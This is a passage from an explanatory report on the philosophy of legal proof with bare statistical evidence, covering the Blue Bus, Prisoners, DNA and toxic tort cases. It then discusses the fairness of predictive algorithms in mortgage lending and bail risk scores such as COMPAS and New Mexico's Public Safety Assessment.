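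The two approaches disagree about DNA. Suppose the police run a sample from a crime scene through a database and find a man who matches, but nothing else connects him to the crime. He may be innocent and match by coincidence, which would be very unlikely but would need no special explanation. Smith accepts that his condition would therefore block a conviction, although courts have convicted people on little more than such a match. For a causal probabilist, the match is trace evidence, and its strength depends on how probable a chance match is. If a million people could have committed the crime and one person in ten million would match by chance, the match raises the odds that the man left the sample from about 1:1,000,000 to about 10:1, a probability of 91 percent. If only one person in a billion would match, the probability is 99.9 percent, but Smith's condition would block a conviction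 in both cases.

Smith also acknowledges that he has not explained why the law should care about normic support. Enoch and colleagues add that a wrongful verdict does just as much harm whether or not the mistake needs explaining.

### Knowledge and blame

The philosopher Sarah Moss holds that legal proof requires knowledge, so jurors in a criminal case must know that the defendant is guilty. Sridharan, reviewing her 2022 paper "Knowledge and Legal Proof" on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, connects this view with the courts' refusal to define reasonable doubt. For civil cases, Sridharan quotes Moss as saying that statistics prove causation only if the jury "knows that causation is more than .5 likely".

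Moss also relies on a moral rule, the "rule of consideration". Under this rule, someone who judges a person by a generalization should keep in mind that the person may be an exception. A juror who does so in Prisoners can't know that Jones is guilty, since Jones may be the one who stood aside. Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, objects that the whole account depends on this rule. Chiao points out that it is unclear whether the rule applies to Blue Bus, because the generalization may be about buses and not about any person.

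In civil cases Moss's view is close to causal probabilism. If jurors can't tell which company's buses are more dangerous, they may not know that the probability is above one half. The two views differ in Prisoners, where Moss can accept that the probability of guilt is 0.99 and still acquit Jones. But the System B argument then applies, because Moss would give up accuracy for knowledge.

The puzzle also arises outside court. Smith thinks it does Joe an injustice to believe he is a thief on the grounds that 99 of the 100 televisions were stolen, even if one never tells anyone. Believing that he is very likely a thief may be fine. In 2012, Enoch and colleagues considered whether blame requires knowledge, and whether a legal finding is proper only when blame would be. They left the idea undeveloped because too many of its steps needed defending. According to Chiao, Enoch and Spectre argue in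 "Statistical Resentment" (2021) that no single analysis will cover all forms of the problem.

Resentment is a problem for the incentive argument, since a shopkeeper's private resentment of Joe has no effect on deterrence. Doubts about causes don't explain much here either, because the shopkeeper may have every reason to accept the figure of 99 percent. A probabilist can reply that a standard of proof governs verdicts, not private feelings. This reply works best for civil claims, where the court may only be deciding who should bear a loss. A criminal conviction is also a form of public blame, so if blame requires more than a high probability, a conviction may too. Chiao is unconvinced that the kind of evidence makes such a moral difference, since an innocent person who spends years in prison is wronged just as much whether the mistake came from statistics or an eyewitness.

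### Justice to the injured person

Ross thinks this debate pays too little attention to people like Mrs Brown. In *Justice in epistemic gaps* (2021), he argues that courts should sometimes impose liability on statistics alone. When someone in a group of possible wrongdoers caused the harm but no evidence shows who, he thinks turning the victim away can be a serious injustice. He draws on lawsuits over negligence in the drug industry and others. He also complains that almost all the rival views oppose bare statistics in both civil and criminal cases.

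If the buses in Blue Bus are equally dangerous, always finding for the company would be wrong in 80 of every 100 such accidents, while always finding against it would be wrong in 20. But if courts always found against it, the company would pay for the 20 accidents its rival caused, and the rival would pay nothing. A causal probabilist can agree with Ross when there is good reason to think the buses equally dangerous. When there isn't, refusing the claim leaves Mrs Brown uncompensated for lack of evidence that she may have had no way to get.

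### Toxic torts as a test

Courts already accept statistical proof in toxic tort cases, a large area of civil law. In these cases, someone sues over an illness that may have come from exposure to a drug or chemical, often many years earlier. Sridharan explains that the plaintiff must prove both general causation, meaning that the substance can cause the illness, and specific causation, meaning that it caused the plaintiff's illness.

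He quotes an example from the Texas Supreme Court's 1997 decision in *Merrell Dow v. Havner*. Suppose that 6 in 1,000 people get a disease without taking a certain drug. If 9 in 1,000 get it after taking the drug, any one patient's illness is still more likely to have another cause. If more than 12 in 1,000 do, the drug may be the more likely cause.

The court's reasoning assumes that 6 of the 9 patients would have fallen ill anyway. On that assumption, the drug caused the other 3 illnesses, and the probability that it caused any one patient's illness is one third. With 12 patients, the probability is (12 − 6) ÷ 12, or one half, which is why the plaintiff needs more than 12. In general, the probability is 1 − 1 ÷ *R*, where *R* is the rate among people who took the drug divided by the rate among people who did not.

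These figures depend on causal assumptions:

- **No confounding.** The people who took the drug would otherwise have had the same 6-in-1,000 rate. If they were already less healthy and 8 in 1,000 would have fallen ill anyway, then 12 cases give a probability of only one third.
- **No protective effect.** The drug never prevents the disease. If it prevented 2 of the 6 ordinary cases and caused 5 new ones, the total would still be 9, but the probability would be five ninths. Without this assumption, the formula gives only a minimum. A plaintiff with more than 12 cases can therefore do without it, but a court that turns away a plaintiff with 9 cannot.
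- **A typical plaintiff.** The plaintiff's own risks resemble those of the people in the study.

Doctors address the last assumption through "differential etiology", trying to rule out other plausible causes of the plaintiff's illness. Suppose that 4 of the 6 ordinary cases come from a rare inherited condition that the plaintiff does not have. That leaves 3 cases from the drug and 2 from other causes, so the probability that the drug caused the plaintiff's illness rises from one third to 60 percent.

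Sridharan argues that this evidence fails Thomson's causal test and lacks both sensitivity and normic support. If one of the unlikely causes had made the plaintiff ill, the doctor would have given the same testimony, and the mistake would need no explanation. The incentive argument accommodates this evidence better, though Sridharan does not discuss it here. A company that sells a safe drug should not face studies showing that it doubles the risk, so relying on such studies gives companies a reason to make their drugs safe. Moss's account can also allow these verdicts, because a jury may learn from a reliable expert that the probability is above one half.

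A causal form of probabilism explains more of what the courts do. They compare what happens with and without the drug, then look for other causes in the plaintiff's own history. A fleet share involves no such comparison. In *Manko v. United States*, a 1986 case, the court said that a doubled risk makes causation more likely than not, but adjusted the figure because the plaintiff's earlier viral illness could have caused the same injuries. Sridharan finds that the courts did not rest liability on a doubled risk in the cases people usually cite to show that it is enough by itself.

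Sridharan's own explanation is that the expert's testimony directly answers the court's question, and the defendant can challenge it. Jurors given a market share must make "private epistemic journeys" to a verdict, assuming, for instance, that Blue Bus runs on that street and that its drivers are no better trained than its rival's. But Sridharan also says that an expert's testimony that Blue Bus was probably responsible because of its market share would not be enough. The defendant could cross-examine that expert too, so the opportunity to challenge the evidence cannot be the whole difference. The expert also needs grounds for connecting the statistic to this particular accident, as the doctor has for connecting the drug to this patient's illness.

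## What the argument means for predictive algorithms

The abstract of *Just probabilities* does not mention algorithms, but Lee-Stronach had written about them two years earlier with the philosopher Annette Zimmermann. Their article, *Proceed with Caution* (2021), discusses lenders, employers and public agencies that use software to predict how people will behave. Both articles use causal reasoning to examine what an institution may do with statistics. The comparisons between them below are this report's interpretation, not Lee-Stronach's.

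### Accurate predictions and unjust procedures

Critics of predictive software often complain about its results, such as too few members of some group getting loans. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that the procedure can also be unjust. Philosophers widely agree that a just procedure must treat like cases alike, but it is often hard to say which cases are alike.

Their main example is an American mortgage lender whose software uses patterns in past loans to estimate how likely each applicant is to default. The law forbids the lender to base decisions on race or gender, and applicants with the same risk get the same decision regardless of either. The predictions are highly accurate.

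Applicant A is a single mother who could not find affordable, reliable childcare, so her employment record has gaps. B and C are a couple in a district that lenders once "redlined", refusing loans there because of the residents' race. The district's schools are underfunded and a polluting highway runs nearby. All three really are likely to default. D is just as likely to default but has suffered little or no disadvantage of this kind. The software treats all four alike, and the lender turns them down.

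Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach deny that these are like cases. A, B and C are poor risks partly because of structural injustice, but D is not. Structural injustice is harm to social groups that arises from the ordinary working of institutions and practices.

In their causal graph, arrows run from structural injustice to both the facts on the application form, such as the postal code, and the risk of default. Structural injustice is therefore a confounder, like the hot weather that makes ice cream sales predict drownings. Suppose that 20 of every 100 borrowers in the redlined district default, compared with 5 of every 100 elsewhere. The postal code will keep predicting defaults while the district stays poor, but it would stop being useful if the district's schools and jobs became as good as those elsewhere. Refusing loans there helps sustain the injustice that makes the predictions accurate.

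Causes play a different role here than in Lee-Stronach's account of legal proof. In Blue Bus, the court has reason to doubt the 80 percent figure because it doesn't know how dangerous each company's buses are. The lender's figure, by contrast, is correct. The confounder would mislead someone asking whether B and C would repay more reliably if they moved house, but the lender only wants to know whether they will repay. The graph shows why they are a poor risk, and whether this should affect the decision is a moral question. Someone could therefore accept the causal account of proof and still side with the lender, or reject it and side against the lender.

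The lender could say that credit risk is the only relevant similarity between loan applicants. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach accept that the maxim of treating like cases alike does not settle this by itself. They assume that any plausible theory of justice includes principles for repairing structural injustice, and argue that private lenders share responsibility for this repair because they help to shape society and have a long history of racial discrimination. A reader who thinks that governments, not banks, are responsible for the repair can accept everything in the graph and still reject the conclusion.

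### Why hiding race and gender fails

The usual legal remedy is to keep race and gender out of the decision, but other facts can stand in for them. Even a neighbourhood's average temperature can stand in for race, because redlined areas have more pavement and fewer trees, which makes them hotter. If software found that temperature predicted loan defaults, it would be picking up the effects of old lending policies.

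Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach would object even if the hiding worked, since a neutral rule tends to preserve inequality when people start from unequal positions. But their main objection is that it keeps decision-makers from seeing what influences their decisions. A lender with no record of its applicants' race can't find out how much race affects its decisions. Missing records cause the same problem in criminal justice. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, studied the risk scores New Mexico's courts use for defendants awaiting trial. They could not check whether the scores worked equally well for different racial groups, because data on race or ethnicity were missing for 64.6 percent of their sample.

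Computer scientists have proposed putting race and gender into the model and then adjusting it until, for example, its error rates are equal across groups. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think this is better than hiding them from the model but can still go wrong. Suppose, in an example they take from the philosopher Katharine Jenkins, that women are less likely than men to have paid work, and Black people less likely than white people. A model that adds the two disadvantages would predict that Black women are the least likely to have jobs. But they might have jobs more often than white women or Black men, because they are under more economic pressure to work and employers consider them suitable for domestic service. Treating Black women as a separate group would correct that prediction, but it would not show whether being refused a loan does more harm to a Black woman than to a white woman with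 the same score.

### What the people using the software must do

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that people who rely on predictive algorithms have three duties. They must not decide how to treat someone based solely on an algorithm's output, which would be "doxastic negligence", or carelessness about what one believes. They must think for themselves about which cases are alike. When they are too unsure, they must suspend belief and look for more information.

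On this argument, a loan officer with a high-risk applicant should ask whether there are options besides approval and refusal, such as a different rate. The officer should also ask whether a refusal would hurt this applicant more than another with the same score, and whether the officer's biases are affecting the comparison. If injustice has clearly put the applicant at a disadvantage, she should get a more lenient rate. If the officer can't tell, the applicant should get the benefit of the doubt while the officer finds out more, though the search may intrude on her privacy.

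Structural injustice affects so many decisions that this much caution might halt lending. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach reply that efficiency is worth little if it helps an institution repeat an injustice on a huge scale. They add that a lender can suspend belief and still act. It could approve more loans to disadvantaged groups and change the policy later if it learns something new.

This doesn't deal with the danger to the borrowers. A, B and C are likely to default, and losing a home can be worse than never getting the mortgage. A lower rate might prevent the default, whereas simply approving the loan might not. To choose well, the lender would have to estimate what would happen under each option, including ones it has never tried. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach point out that predictive software can't help with this, because its data contain only what has already happened.

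They also hold that only humans can deliberate in the way these duties require. A footnote limits the claim to the time before trustworthy artificial general intelligence, which they considered a distant prospect in 2021. Lee-Stronach does not return to it in his later work on automated decisions. The claim is plausible for software that turns a fixed list of inputs into a score, since such software can't ask why A was out of work. But a conversational AI system can ask her and suggest loan terms that nobody had listed, so the limits of scoring software are no longer enough to show that only a human could do the job. It still matters whether the system is trustworthy and who would answer to A for a bad decision.

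### Risk scores at bail hearings

In January 2026, Multnomah County in Oregon described pretrial risk assessments as widespread in American courts. New Mexico uses one called the Public Safety Assessment in 12 of its 13 judicial districts to score defendants based on their personal characteristics and criminal history. Severson and colleagues checked the scores against 10,872 felony cases from two districts. Of the defendants rated least likely to miss court, 90 percent appeared, compared with 48.5 percent of those rated most likely to miss it. About 92 percent of those rated least likely to offend had no new arrests or charges, compared with about 60 percent of those rated most likely to offend. The tool was worse at predicting violent crime. The researchers recommend that judges use it to aid their case-by-case judgment, not to replace it.

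The best-known dispute about such scores concerns COMPAS, a tool that many American states and localities use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Yet defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, regardless of race.

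An invented example shows how both can be true. Two groups each have 100 defendants. In each group, 60 percent of the people labeled high-risk reoffend, as do 20 percent of those labeled low-risk. The tool labels 50 people high-risk in the first group and 20 in the second. Among the people who don't reoffend, 20 of 60 (33 percent) are labeled high-risk in the first group, compared with 8 of 72 (11 percent) in the second. When two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can give scores the same meaning in each group and also make both kinds of error at equal rates across the groups.

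The principle of treating like cases alike does not settle what makes an algorithm fair, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, because it could mean either that people who are equally likely to reoffend should get the same score or that people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend.

Many people feel that a court should not jail someone because of how other people behaved. Chiao compares two bail hearings to test this feeling. At the first, the judge defers to a tool that weighs the defendant's age, sex and alleged offence, and keeps him in jail. The judge at the second has no tool. She considers the same facts, along with his demeanour, criminal record, lack of steady work and drug problems, and also keeps him in jail. She too relies on generalizations, such as the belief that people without steady work are more likely to flee, even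 though she may seem to treat him more as an individual. The main difference is that someone has tested the tool's generalizations against data. Biased arrests are no reason to prefer the judge, since they also determine which defendants she sees.

Chiao adds that a court deciding bail has to find only that the defendant is unusually likely to flee or offend, not that he will. How often similar people do so is direct evidence of that likelihood. In Prisoners, by contrast, the question is whether Jones attacked the guard. A 40 percent chance of a new arrest or charge, as in New Mexico's highest-risk group, may be just what a judge needs to know at a bail hearing, though it would fall short even of the civil standard if the court had to find that the defendant would offend.

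The usual doubts about bare statistics are therefore weaker here, but causes still matter because the judge has to choose what to do. Severson and colleagues left out defendants who stayed in custody throughout their cases, so their figures describe people the courts had released. A judge also needs to know how reminders, supervision or jail would change a particular defendant's risk. If a defendant misses hearings because he has no transport, a lift to court may work as well as jail, but the judge can't tell that from the score.

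Insisting on individualized evidence can also protect an unjust system. Chiao's example is *McCleskey v. Kemp*, a 1987 case in which a man facing execution offered statistics showing that Georgia imposed the death penalty far more often on people who killed white victims. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that even if the statistics were sound, he had not shown that any official had discriminated against him personally. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach worry about this kind of pattern, which an inquiry into one official's conduct could easily miss.

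### Some burglary or this one

Lee-Stronach comes closest to connecting algorithms with legal proof in *Liberalism and Automated Injustice*, a chapter for a handbook on liberalism. The chapter classifies the ways automated decisions can go wrong, one of which is that the institution gives its software the wrong problem to solve. For instance, a welfare agency might use software designed to recover as much money as possible from people it considers overpaid. That goal would not prevent the software from billing people who owe nothing, however good its data were.

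He then asks whether institutions should treat decisions about individuals as prediction problems at all. He suggests one might argue that a court deciding liability should instead look for the best explanation of the evidence, but he leaves the question open. On a causal account, explanation and probability go together, because a court needs some idea of how the evidence came about before it can calculate a probability, though legal scholars often present them as alternatives.

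Di Bello and colleagues also distinguish predictions from verdicts. Profiling evidence shows that a defendant has lasting traits, such as a criminal record, shared by people who commit such crimes more often than others. They argue that in a burglary case, this evidence supports the generic claim that the defendant has committed or will commit some burglary, but not the specific claim that he committed the one he is charged with. They think profiles are less controversial in bail decisions partly because those decisions are about future offences in general. On their view, a risk score could help a judge decide on bail and still be useless as evidence of guilt.

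Their figures don't support such a strong conclusion. They imagine four equally common kinds of burglary, in which 40, 70, 90 and 95 percent of the burglars have a record, an average of about 74 percent. If 1 percent of the population has a record, the likelihood ratio is 74 for burglary in general and 40 for the first kind, a daytime burglary in a wealthy area.

A ratio of 40 is still large, compared with only 4 for Mrs Brown's bystander. In a town of 10,000 possible burglars, 100 would have a record, and each of them would have a 0.4 percent chance of being the culprit, up from 0.01 percent but still far too low to convict anyone. If independent evidence had already put the probability of guilt at 50 percent, however, the record would raise it to about 98 percent.

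Di Bello and colleagues reply that a court often won't know which kind of burglary it is dealing with, so the ratio is undefined. But on their figures, the ratio is between 40 and 95 in every case. It would fall to 1 only if burglars of the relevant kind were no more likely than anyone else to have a record. They have shown that a court should not simply apply the average for all burglaries, much as it should not apply the fleet share in Blue Bus, but not that the record is worthless.

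On a causal approach, the better reason for doubt is how the defendant became a suspect. If the police found him by going through a list of convicted burglars, every suspect would have a record whether guilty or not, and the ratio among those suspects would be 1. The same doubt applies to *United States v. Vue*, a 1994 case about two brothers of Hmong ancestry. According to police data, 95 percent of Minneapolis smuggling cases involved the Hmong, a Southeast Asian ethnic group that made up 6 percent of the population. Taken at face value, those figures would raise a 50 percent probability of guilt to more than 90 percent. But if officers mostly searched parcels addressed to Hmong households, most of the smugglers they caught would be Hmong even if other people smuggled just as often.

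### Traits that people can avoid

If profiles are sometimes good evidence, any objection to them in those cases has to be about fairness. In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, Jorgensen (2021) interprets the right to be "treated as an individual" as a right to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law. She sets three conditions for using a trait to predict crime. People must be able to control whether they have the trait. They must be able to know that it will count against them. And anyone who bears an unavoidable extra burden must get benefits that outweigh it.

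Buying large quantities of ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that can be made into a bomb, could meet these conditions. A person's age, race, gender, neighbourhood, income or earlier contact with the police could not meet them. A criminal conviction is harder to classify, since the person could have avoided the crime but can't now remove the record.

The police might want to keep the traits secret so that criminals can't avoid detection by changing them. Jorgensen answers that if a trait is closely tied to the crime, people who avoid it will also be less likely to commit the crime. Software that finds unexpected patterns in old data creates another problem, because it can make harmless behaviour count against people who had no way of knowing it would.

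She also doubts that complicated models are worth their lack of transparency. COMPAS uses up to 137 facts about a person and is correct about 68 percent of the time. In a 2018 study, a simple formula with seven facts did about as well, and one with only age and the number of previous convictions did slightly better. Age is still on her list of forbidden traits, but dropping it may not always reduce accuracy much. Severson and colleagues cite an earlier study in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, which found that the age-related factors did little to predict new crimes.

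Jorgensen concludes that her conditions rule out the most common uses of prediction in bail decisions and against street crime. She is more hopeful about using it against fraud and other white-collar crime, where each offence has more victims and extra scrutiny is little more than a nuisance to the mostly well-off suspects. Using scores only to release low-risk defendants would not fully satisfy her, because the benefits would go mainly to people without signs of disadvantage. Once only marginalized groups bore the remaining burdens, there might be too little political will to finish the reform.

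Her first condition, like the incentive argument against bare statistics, concerns whether people can change how the law treats them by changing what they do. But it rests on fairness, so it does not depend on how many people the threat of punishment deters.

Jorgensen mainly asks whether each person has a good enough chance of avoiding a trait. She credits Lee-Stronach with the further point that nobody's chances should be much worse than other people's. This matters for traits that anyone can avoid in principle but some people can avoid more easily. For example, moving out of a high-crime neighbourhood is much easier for people with money.
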